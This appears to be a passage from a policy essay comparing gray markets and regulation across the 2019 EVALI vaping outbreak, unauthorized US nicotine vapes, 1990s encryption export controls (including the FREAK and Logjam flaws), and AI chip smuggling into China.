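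The CDC then tested fluid from the patients' lungs, which doctors treating severe cases sometimes collect by rinsing part of the lung. In *Vitamin E Acetate in Bronchoalveolar-Lavage Fluid Associated with EVALI* (New England Journal of Medicine, December 2019), Blount, Karwowski and colleagues compared fluid from 51 patients in 16 states with fluid from 99 healthy volunteers. They found vitamin E acetate in 48 of the patients and none of the volunteers. They also tested for other suspected substances, including plant oils, coconut oil and petroleum products, and found almost none. The three patients without vitamin E acetate had only "probable" diagnoses, and other illnesses could explain their symptoms.

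Eleven of the 51 patients had denied vaping THC in the previous three months, but the same lung fluid samples contained THC or its traces in nine of those eleven. Nationally, 14% of the patients with known substance use said they had used only nicotine. That figure is probably too high, because some patients who vaped THC denied it.

The comparison group was not ideal. The volunteers came from an Ohio State University study of smoking, and 90 of the 99 gave their samples before 2019, when the additive was rare. Only 18 used e-cigarettes, all with nicotine. A better group would have been healthy people who vaped street THC in the summer of 2019, since some of them may have inhaled the additive without falling ill. Blount and colleagues also acknowledged that vitamin E acetate might only be a marker for another poison, but they could not find one that had accompanied it across the country and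 appeared or increased sharply in 2019. Later laboratory work at Roswell Park, a cancer center in Buffalo, found that inhaled vitamin E acetate damages lungs.

The timing also fits. Ten illicit products that Minnesota police seized in 2018 contained no vitamin E acetate, while all 20 THC products they seized in September 2019 contained it. The state's investigators cautioned in *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients* that these were small samples. If they are representative, someone who examined illicit THC cartridges in 2018 and reported no sudden lung injuries would have been right, but people were dying a year later. An unsupervised supplier can change the recipe without telling anyone, so a gray market's good safety record may not last.

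### What officials did before they knew

In the first months of the outbreak, government health agencies and medical organizations advised people to stop all vaping. In September 2019, Massachusetts announced a four-month ban on sales of all vaping products, including legal nicotine ones. Washington and Colorado later adopted a narrower ban on vitamin E acetate as an ingredient, while Oregon asked its licensed cannabis shops to review their products. Smith and Goniewicz (2020), in *E-cigarette or vaping product use–associated lung injury and state-level cannabis policies*, describe these measures and suggest that the Massachusetts ban may have either protected people or driven them to illicit sellers.

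Massachusetts had a reasonable case for acting, since more than half of patients reported using nicotine and some reported using only nicotine. But its ban also covered THC vapes sold in licensed cannabis shops. Anyone who kept vaping THC in the state had to rely on old stock, trips to other states or the dealers whose cartridges were causing the injuries.

Officials who told people to stop all vaping were making a broad version of the danger argument, treating the illness as evidence against the whole technology. Supporters of vaping blamed the illicit THC trade and thought the illness's name was misleading. Vaping360's *Its Reputation Stained, CDC Closes the Books on EVALI* accused the CDC of conflating nicotine e-cigarettes with contaminated THC cartridges. Vaping360, an outlet for vapers, has the stronger case. The FDA found no vitamin E acetate in 197 nicotine products linked to patients,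 which makes physical sense because nicotine liquid is thin and a thick additive would spoil it. The CDC's final advice was aimed mainly at THC products from informal sources, although the agency would not rule out other chemicals in some cases.

That defense covers only EVALI. Nicotine vapes could still addict teenagers or harm lungs slowly, and neither harm would have caused a wave of emergency admissions. The ban on fruit and candy flavors that the federal government proposed during the outbreak would not have affected the vitamin E acetate in THC cartridges.

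### States with and without legal cannabis

The lung-fluid study identified a chemical, but it had no group of people who vaped THC from licensed shops, so it could not establish whether THC vapes were dangerous in general or only when they came from dealers. Harm in a gray market may come from the product or from the way sellers supply it, as when a reseller of Claude secretly swaps in a cheaper model. Only a comparison with supervised supply can show which is responsible, and legal cannabis in some states made a rough comparison possible.

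*Association of State Marijuana Legalization Policies for Medical and Recreational Use* (Wing, Bradford and colleagues, 2020) groups the 50 states and Washington, DC, by their cannabis laws at the start of 2019. States with recreational cannabis shops averaged 1.7 EVALI cases per million people, compared with 8.1 in states that prohibited cannabis and 8.8 in states that allowed it only for medical use. About the same share of adults used e-cigarettes in each group, so overall vaping rates do not explain the gap. Medical programs may not have lowered the rate because most people who vaped THC for pleasure did not qualify and still had to buy from dealers.

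Smith and Goniewicz counted cases per 100,000 people who had used cannabis in the past month, which is closer to the population at risk. The rate was 5.2 in the seven states with open recreational shops and 15.9 in 14 states with no legal access. Massachusetts was the exception among the legal states at 15.8, and without it their rate falls to 4.0.

*The inverse association of state cannabis vaping prevalence*, a study of 13 states, found that states where more people vaped cannabis had lower rates of lung injury. If vaping THC were dangerous in itself, those states should have had higher rates.

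All three studies compare states at one point in time, and states differ in many ways besides their cannabis laws. Wing and colleagues had to use the midpoints of ranges because the CDC did not publish exact counts by state. Doctors in some states may have reported cases more diligently than doctors in others, and nobody has national figures on how many cannabis users vape it. The rates also vary widely within each legal category. Among states with no legal access, Smith and Goniewicz's figures run from 4.7 in Alabama to 32.4 in Iowa. This variation could mean contaminated cartridges traveled through particular dealers' networks, but that cannot be determined from state totals.

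Supervision did not make every legal product safe either. Oregon received reports that implicated legally bought cannabis vapes, and 16% of the THC users who named a source had used only commercial sources. The CDC's "commercial" category included pop-up and smoke shops as well as licensed dispensaries, so the 16% figure is a poor measure of how often supervised products hurt people.

The evidence is fairly strong that most of the harm came from the illicit supply, but how much legal shops protected people is much less certain. This case supports the argument for regulation better than American betting does, where measured harm rose after legalization. A licensed cannabis shop can remove a contaminant from a cartridge, but a licensed bookmaker still sells the losing bets that cause the harm.

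### Disposable vapes in 2025 and 2026

Most nicotine vapes Americans buy still lack FDA authorization. Under a 2009 law, a company needs that authorization to sell a new tobacco product, and the agency can grant it only if it finds the product "appropriate for the protection of public health". By December 2025 it had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, all tobacco or menthol flavored. Shops openly sell thousands of others, many of them disposable and in fruit or candy flavors.

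Estimates of the illegal share depend on what the researchers count.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts as illegal | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Initiative | March 2024 | Everything without authorization | 86% |
| Reuters | 2024 | Unauthorized flavored disposables only | 35% |
| Altria | 2025 | "Illicit" products, by the company's estimate | over 70% |
| Schoute and colleagues | December 2025 | Everything without authorization, allowing for relabeled products | 69% |

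The highest figure is from Truth Initiative, an anti-tobacco group that checked store sales against the 34 products the FDA had authorized by then. The lowest is from Reuters' *Illegal U.S. vape sales worth at least $2.4 billion in 2024* (2025). Familiar American brands account for much of the gap. *Regional variations and market share of FDA authorised products* (Ganz, LaVake and colleagues, 2025) found that Vuse, JUUL and NJOY made up 57.5% of sales in 2024, while authorized products made up only 13.8%. So unauthorized products from those three brands were at least 43.7% of the market, or about half of all illegal sales. The "86% illicit" figure therefore includes these brands as well as anonymous imports.

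The newest estimate of the illegal share of e-cigarette sales is in *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026). It counts a product as authorized if it probably matches one on the FDA's list under a changed label. Without those probable matches, the illegal share would be 77%. The data leave out vape shops and online sales, where the share may well be higher. Some of the fall from 86% happened because the FDA authorized five more products in the meantime, which made their sales legal without any change in what people bought.

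Burr (2026), a former senator from North Carolina, makes the regulation argument in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*. Writing in December 2026, he used the 86% figure, which describes sales from more than two years earlier, to argue that the FDA should authorize more products. Altria, which sells both cigarettes and vapes, wants stronger enforcement. Its chief executive told investors that illicit products were over 70% of the category, according to CSP Daily News' *Altria's fourth quarter revenues dip*. Altria also blames unauthorized disposables for reducing its cigarette sales, according to AP's *Altria earnings fall short amid lower cigarette sales*. If that is true, some smokers have switched to something that is probably less harmful, so the lost sales are weak evidence of harm.

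The youth figures are just as open to interpretation. In the 2025 National Youth Tobacco Survey, 5.2% of middle and high school students, about 1.4 million, had vaped in the past 30 days. Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026) report in *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* that almost two-thirds of them had used Geek Bar, a Chinese brand without FDA authorization.

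*Flavored vapes and pouches are abundant. Youth use is near record lows* (Bentley, 2026), written for the Reason Foundation, makes the harmlessness argument that bans are "wholly unnecessary" because flavored vapes are everywhere and youth use has plunged. Seaman Jones and her co-authors suggest that comprehensive flavor restrictions and higher prices could prevent youth use. Stanton Glantz, a longtime tobacco-control researcher who worked on the main report of the 2025 National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS), accepts that use is declining but argues in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA's permissive policy* (2026) that the results count against the FDA's leniency.

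Bentley has a point that youth vaping fell despite abundant flavors, but a ban might still achieve something, because use might have fallen further with fewer flavored vapes on sale. Reuters found that sales of unauthorized flavored disposables in tracked stores dropped by a quarter between 2023 and 2024, so the supply may have been shrinking too, unless buyers had moved to vape shops. The survey is also less reliable than it looks, because only 36% of the schools that researchers approached took part. The fall from just under 6% in 2024 is within the margin of error, though the longer decline is much larger. The survey measures use, so it can't show whether unauthorized vapes injure teenagers more than authorized ones would.

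In May 2026 the FDA authorized fruit-flavored vapes for the first time. On May 8 it formally announced that it would generally not prioritize action against unauthorized products whose applications it had accepted and filed. The FDA still describes such products as illegal in its guidance. Some of the agency's enforcement staff learned of the policy only the night before, after months of industry complaints about the commissioner, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). So the policy is poor evidence that the FDA's scientists had reviewed these products and found them safe. The maker of Naked 100, a flavored liquid, has since asked a federal court to let it help defend the policy, Law360 reported. In August an appeals court separately threw out FDA denials covering more than 1.2 million flavored products, according to Anderson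 (2026), in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*.

The guidance includes a version of the comparison that was missing in 2019. According to NACS, the convenience-store trade group, one of the guidance's warning signs is a product with more unexpected adverse reactions than authorized products have. The FDA would need to compare rates per user, because unauthorized vapes outsell authorized ones by more than two to one and would produce more reports even if they were equally safe. It would also need to know who makes each device, but foreign manufacturers do not yet have to register with the agency or list their products. The FDA (2026) proposed in June to require both.

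## Cryptography exports in the 1990s

In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption because it feared that its intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read foreign messages. Outsiders could not count how many messages would become unreadable, so the public argument was mostly about how many encryption products foreigners could already get without American help.

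Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its main users were armed forces, diplomats and spies, and American law treated it as a weapon. It was on the Munitions List, so exporting it required the State Department's approval. By the 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted it too.

### Why the government required licenses

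The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had the most influence over what the State Department would license. Americans could use any encryption at home, so export controls were the only effective way for the agency to limit the encryption it would encounter abroad, according to Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report that Congress had requested, notes that senior intelligence officials knew they would eventually be able to read fewer communications. They wanted export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, and the licensing process also let them inspect American products and influence their design. This makes it harder to prove that the controls were futile, because a rule meant to cause delay can succeed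 even though use abroad keeps growing.

The government made exceptions, usually allowing strong encryption for banks and the foreign offices of American companies. In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the government that let companies export mass-market programs under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if the keys were only 40 bits long. The Council's committee looked for an analysis behind the number 40, found none, and supposed that it was a political compromise.

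### What a 40-bit key was worth

A key is a string of bits, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys until one works, and every extra bit doubles the work. Compared with a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), takes 2^16 times as long to search, and a 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as long.

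In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tried about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every possible key. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the same computer could test longer keys just as quickly.

| Key length | Possible keys | Work compared with 40 bits | Time to try every key |
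|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 65,536 times | about 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1 × 10^26 times | about 1.3 × 10^25 years |

Faster machines soon made 56-bit keys look weak too, though no plausible machine could try every 128-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a custom machine built for less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

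The 40-bit limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption in shops and offered a 40-bit version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the 40-bit version because it was easier to get. The Council's committee concluded that export controls had pushed large companies toward a "lowest common denominator" that they could sell everywhere.

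### PGP goes abroad

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, and gave it away. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it, so two people who have never met can write to each other securely. Someone else posted the program on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, where people in any country could copy it. Zimmermann had said it was not for use outside the United States.

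In 1993 it emerged that federal investigators were examining whether Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had broken the export laws. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then PGP was one of the most widely used systems for secure email. Their decision did not settle whether he had broken the law or whether PGP had done any damage.

PGP was available free abroad through a gray market. Its foreign users broke no law, except in a few countries such as France and Russia that restricted encryption, and the American government knew about them. It was unclear whether even posting the program on the internet was illegal, because the rules did not define when that became an export. A State Department letter of March 1994 added to the confusion. In it, the department appeared to tell a lawyer that his client could post encryption software in a file whose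 name changed every few minutes, as long as a public notice gave the current name and warned that the software was for Americans and Canadians only.

The Council's committee offered a more sensible reason for the investigation than the rules did. It wrote that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would threaten nobody, but 20 million might. The NSA listened to very large numbers of people, most of whom would not bother to encrypt unless it was easy. A few determined users were already beyond its reach, so it needed to keep encryption from becoming a habit for everyone else. But the export rules did not mention the number of users, so the government had to treat one free program as if it were a shipment of arms.

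Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* included working computer code, both in print and on a disk. When the engineer Philip Karn asked for a ruling, the State Department let him export the book but not the disk. Cryptographers ridiculed the distinction, asking whether the government thought terrorists couldn't type. The committee saw some merit in the government's reasoning, because typing in code takes effort and introduces mistakes, and a policy of denial depends on many small obstacles.

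In 1997 PGP's supporters exported the source code of a new version as printed books, more than 6,000 pages in all. Volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors. Moving the code on paper was a real obstacle, but they had to overcome it only once, after which anybody could download the result.

### Foreign availability as a legal test

The software industry wanted the government to treat encryption as an ordinary commercial product, partly because commercial export law contained the foreign availability test. According to the National Research Council's history of the policy, Congress first recommended that officials consider whether buyers could get a controlled item elsewhere in the Export Administration Act of 1969. Later laws and regulations turned the recommendation into today's test of a foreign product's source, quantity and quality.

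These conditions are hard to apply to encryption software. An American program copied to a server in Finland is still American, but PGP soon relied on IDEA, a Swiss cipher, and included code written by foreign volunteers. The condition about quantity means little because anyone can copy software. Quality is hard to judge because a bad cipher's output looks just like a good one's. The biggest problem is that the NSA cared about which encryption people used, and the test measures only what they can get.

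Foreign availability did not matter in law because the munitions rules, as Altman and McGlone point out, had no exception for encryption that people could easily get abroad. In 1994 Representative Maria Cantwell proposed moving mass-market encryption to the Commerce Department, which had to consider foreign availability. According to the National Research Council, national security officials preferred the munitions law, which let them decide each case on its merits and keep their reasons secret. Cantwell's bill never passed, but in return the administration promised to study the international market.

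When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, he suspended the foreign availability test for it. He told Congress that these exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products in a particular case but did not have to. The companies therefore got the transfer without the legal test that had made it valuable to them. The government could refuse a license even if it accepted the surveys showing that foreign products were available.

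### Counting foreign products

Trusted Information Systems, an American computer security company, began counting foreign encryption products in April 1993. Lance Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University, worked on the count and later led an update. The company presented its findings to Congress, and critics of the export controls cited them widely. By December 1997 the company had found 656 products from 29 countries.

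*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them, about a fifth, had encryption stronger than DES. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. The researchers had posted a call for information on mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web. Some of the increase may have come from better searching, since they spent most of their time looking for new foreign products. Part of their funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP.

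In January 1996, the Commerce Department and the NSA released the study that Cantwell's bill had prompted. The NSA examined 28 foreign programs and found some of them less secure than their makers advertised, according to the Commerce Department's press release, which the Federation of American Scientists reprints in *PRD/NSC 48*. The department did not specify how many in that release. The two agencies also found no foreign general-purpose software, such as word processors, with built-in encryption.

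The study also found, awkwardly for the government, that customers could not tell how strong a product was, so they sometimes chose a foreign program labeled "DES" over an American one accurately labeled as 40-bit. A bad foreign product could therefore take sales from American companies while leaving its buyers easy to spy on. That would hurt the software industry without hurting the NSA, which may help explain why the two sides drew different conclusions from the same products.

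The Council's committee examined the survey's quality more closely. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for the more than 800 products it had found by then, but copies of fewer than a tenth. The committee read some of the brochures and manuals and found that some products allowed or encouraged weak keys. One British program accepted keys of a single character. A Danish one used DES but took its key from eight typed characters, so eight lowercase letters would give a key worth about 38 bits, less than the American export limit. The manual for another product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum" as a key.

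American products were not clearly better than foreign ones. The committee cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who, in under two hours, opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Both sides could be right, because much of the software in both places was poor.

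How widely people used encryption mattered more than whether it was available. Corporations bought most business software, and they wanted encryption built into programs they already used, from a company that provided technical support. Free programs on the internet rarely offered this. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so a rule on them affected the technology most people used. The committee concluded that export controls had made a real difference in slowing the worldwide use of encryption.

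Few people abroad used encryption, but few Americans did either, though no law stopped them. This weakens both sides' evidence, because low use abroad might have come from the export rules, from a general lack of interest in security, or from both. The United States was the obvious comparison group, and its low use suggests that the NSA's supporters were giving the controls too much credit.

A few foreign companies had found customers for strong encryption. The German company Brokat grew quickly by selling banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers offered. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a federal advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that routed traffic from 40-bit browsers through its own software with 128-bit keys, so customers could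 keep their American browsers without the 40-bit limit. These cases are better evidence against the controls than a count of 805 products, because customers who wanted strong encryption bought it from foreign companies. But the customers were mostly banks, which the American government had been fairly willing to let American companies supply.

### Counting the harm

Both sides also estimated the damage, and the industry's estimates were larger. One survey found $160 million in known lost sales for 1993. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Congress that year that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was "at risk". The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company chief executives, estimated that companies could be exposed to losses of $30 billion to $60 billion on computer systems in 2000. *Confronting a Crisis*, a commentary in *Reason* magazine on the Council's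 report, referred to "as much as $60 billion in lost sales", presenting the top of a range of possible exposure as a forecast of losses.

Lost sales were hard to estimate partly because they were hard to define. If a foreign customer avoided American companies that were also more expensive, no one could say whether the export rules were the reason. Encryption might also be a minor feature of a large computer system, and the industry's higher estimates counted the whole system. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a reasonable minimum.

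Officials who wanted restrictions made a stronger claim about the stakes but offered fewer numbers. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, FBI director Louis Freeh forecast that the spread of encryption without police access would "devastate" the fight against crime. The administration would not list the cases that encryption had damaged.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, looked for them with William Baugh, a former FBI official. Denning had been a prominent academic supporter of the Clipper chip, a 1993 government design for encrypting phone calls that would have let officials with legal authority recover the keys. She and Baugh interviewed investigators and collected news reports. Their *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1997) presented the results, and *Encryption and Evolving Technologies* (1998) was a longer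 version.

They estimated that at least 500 criminal cases worldwide had involved encryption and that the number was growing by 50% to 100% a year. The FBI's computer forensics team encountered it in about 2% of 350 cases in 1994 and 5% to 6% of 500 in 1996, or about seven cases and then 25 to 30. In most of the cases they heard about, encryption did not stop the investigation, because suspects gave up their keys, police guessed a password or found it on the disk, or other evidence was enough.

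Supporters of restriction had expected Denning and Baugh's study to help them, but Denning stepped back from her earlier position after finishing it. She and Baugh had examined how often encryption actually defeated the police, which was the question the argument needed answered. Their sample missed any criminals whose encrypted messages kept them from coming to police attention, because police could report only the encryption they ran into. Growth from seven cases to 30 is also too small a base for a forecast, though it was reasonable to expect more cases.

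The FBI later showed how easily such a count can go wrong. In 2017 and 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, campaigned for police access to encrypted phones and repeatedly said that the bureau had been unable to open about 7,800 of them in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 the FBI admitted that this was a large overcount. According to The Washington Post, the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The bureau blamed programming errors, saying it had kept records in three databases and counted some phones more than once.

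The miscount was probably an honest mistake, but the FBI had used the figure in speeches and testimony for months before anyone caught it. Outsiders could not have caught it because only the bureau had the phones. Even the correct count would have included phones that made no difference to a case and left out any that investigators never bothered to submit.

### How the rules changed

In October 1996 the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop a key recovery system within two years. Such a system keeps a spare copy of each key, or another means of access, which the police can use with legal authority. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. The Justice Department also got a vote on encryption policy, which made helping American police one purpose of the export rules. The new rules took effect at the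 end of the year.

Foreign customers had little reason to buy software that would let Americans recover their keys, and Altman and McGlone asked whether a French company would accept such software. The administration gradually gave up on the plan. In 1998 it allowed 56-bit exports to all but a few countries with no promise of key recovery. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a small charity, had already used its own machine to break a 56-bit key.

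On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any strength after a technical review, except to seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that the formal rule followed on January 14, 2000, and that the government relaxed controls further that October for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. The government still required a review before sale and reports afterward, and it could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Programmers could also publish encryption source code online if they notified the government, and the rules have since added a comparable exemption for published model weights.

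The count of foreign products may have contributed to this. Hoffman presented his survey to Congress in June 1999, three months before the announcement, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes it as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. But the government also faced other pressures. In May 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated the right to free speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Bills to loosen the controls were moving through both houses of Congress, and online shopping was growing fast. Nobody can separate the survey's effect from these pressures. The administration never formally accepted the foreign availability argument.

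### What later events bear out

Encryption use rose slowly after export controls were loosened in January 2000, which suggests that the controls had not been the main obstacle. The share of web pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection did not reach half until early 2017. PGP never became popular, partly because it was hard to use. In an experiment published in 1999, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with it, and only four succeeded. The Council's committee was right to doubt that the controls alone explained low use, and to expect that people would adopt encryption once it was built into products they already had.

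Freeh's forecast was wrong about the 2000s and partly right about the 2010s. American courts publish a yearly report on wiretaps, and from 2001 it recorded how often encryption kept investigators from reading what they had intercepted. No jurisdiction reported such a case until 2012, when there were four. The number rose sharply as phones and messaging apps began encrypting by default, and in 2019 state and federal investigators reported more than 400 wiretaps that they could not decipher. These figures leave out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption to block them. Even so, "devastate" is too strong, since phones also gave the police location records and other evidence they had never had before.

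The effect on the NSA remains mostly secret. Documents that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had spent heavily on getting around encryption, including by covertly influencing the design of commercial products, so it had found other ways to read at least some of what it wanted. The documents can't show how much it missed, or how much sooner it would have begun missing things if the government had dropped the controls in 1991. A delay of several years may have been very valuable to the agency.

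The National Research Council was therefore right on its two main points, that export controls had an effect for some years and that the wide use of encryption was inevitable in the long run. Its committee had also argued that the debate did not depend on classified material. The 13 of its 16 members who had security clearances concluded that the secret details mattered to particular operations but not to the general direction of policy. This is some reassurance to a public that could not check the government's claims, though the public still had to trust the committee.

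### FREAK and Logjam

The worst known side effect of the 40-bit rule appeared 15 years after the government dropped it. The rule also limited the keys that two computers use to agree securely on a 40-bit key. These were often RSA keys, whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. To qualify for easy export, a product could use RSA numbers of at most 512 bits. (These lengths are not comparable with the ones in the table, since factoring a number is much easier than trying every value.) The designers of the protocol that protects web connections therefore included "export-grade" options so that a foreign browser could connect to an American server.

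After 2000 nobody needed these options, but many servers went on supporting them. In March 2015 researchers, including a team at INRIA, the French institute where Damien Doligez had broken a 40-bit Netscape message in 1995, announced a flaw called FREAK. It worked as follows:

1. An attacker who controls part of the connection, such as the wireless network in a café, intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption.
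2. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can then read or alter what passes between them.

Breaking a weak key took seven hours, too long to do during a live connection, but many servers reused the same key for as long as they were running, so an attacker could break it in advance. The bug affected Apple's browser and those on many Android phones, and later tests found it in Microsoft's too. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply a weak key. The NSA's website was among them, and the researchers used it to demonstrate the attack.

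In May 2015 an overlapping group announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so even a correctly working browser could be vulnerable. Most of the servers at risk used the same 512-bit number. After a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Around 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

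Nobody has publicly documented an attack on ordinary users through either flaw, so the researchers measured exposure rather than attacks. An attack would have left little trace, and nearly all attacks may have gone undetected. Millions of people who had never heard of the export rules were relying on connections that the rules had made easier to break. A government can repeal an order to build a weaker product, but it can't remove the product from everyone's computers. In the 1990s the industry estimated its lost sales in billions of dollars, but hardly anyone counted the harm from weak options that would still be running in 2015.

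### Where the comparison with AI fails

Opponents of restrictions on AI often cite the 1990s as proof that controlling software is futile and that officials exaggerate its dangers. The comparison is fair in that people can copy a published model as they copied PGP, but it fails on the kind of harm each side expected.

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Someone in Prague who downloaded PGP became harder to spy on but gained no new way to hurt anyone directly. The US government feared that it would miss crimes and attacks that people could already commit. AI models can help a user break into computers, write convincing frauds or possibly make weapons, and the damage falls on other people. The spread of encryption without an obvious disaster is therefore weak evidence that AI models would spread as safely.

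The two cases also differ in who has evidence of harm. In the 1990s only the NSA and the police knew which messages they could not read, so only the people warning of harm could measure it. Victims of an AI-assisted attack usually know that something has happened to them, though they may never learn that the attacker used AI. Developers of closed models can see some of the misuse on their own servers.

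FREAK and Logjam show the danger of weakening a product that protects people, but many AI restrictions don't do that. A browser with a 40-bit key protected all its users badly, while a model that refuses to help make a nerve agent still works for nearly everyone. The encryption case applies better to AI tools that find security flaws. Defenders use these tools to repair software and attackers use them to break in, so keeping them from foreigners may also leave software that Americans use less secure.

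## AI chips smuggled into China

AI chips should be easier for the American government to control than encryption was, because nobody can copy a chip. Evasion should be easier for researchers to count for the same reason, but they still don't have a precise count. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia launched in March 2023.

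### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. The rule's stated aim was to keep China from using advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and for intelligence and surveillance (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) that Washington also wanted to preserve its lead in AI.

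Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that were just within the limits. Chinese companies bought the A800 and H800, which were 10% to 30% slower than the chips sold elsewhere, until the bureau banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the much weaker H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the Commerce Department required a license for it. The department reversed itself in July, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

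In November 2026 the bureau restricted the remote use of chips in foreign data centers and began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Officials saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in those countries would pass the chips on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

### How the chips get in

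Smugglers usually buy through a shell company in Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, retell a case that The Information uncovered:

1. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia.
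2. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address.
3. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center and put the chips there, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them.
4. Some weeks later the chips went on to the buyer in China.

Other smugglers have labeled shipments as tea or toys. Quartz mentions chips packed with live lobsters.

Some smuggling attempts fail. In March 2026 federal authorities accused three men of inventing customers in Thailand to hide buyers in China. According to Gerut's account of the court records, one of them drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China, and his partner told him to delete the mention. The men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but a company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a second order, for 500 servers, also fell through.

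Once the chips are in China, sellers can advertise them openly, because reselling them doesn't break Chinese law. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers on three Chinese websites. H100s are the best evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia launched the chip after the controls began in October 2022. An A100 on sale in Shenzhen might have arrived lawfully before then.

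American investigators can do little about these sellers. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit the bureau's inquiries inside China. In 2024 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Three reported smuggling deals earned an estimated $140 million, while the bureau's yearly enforcement budget was $55 million. Congress has since added $44 million.

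Some American officials may also have tolerated the trade. A November 2026 New York Times article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), reported that a Commerce Department inquiry into a Singaporean company stopped suddenly. A source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI.

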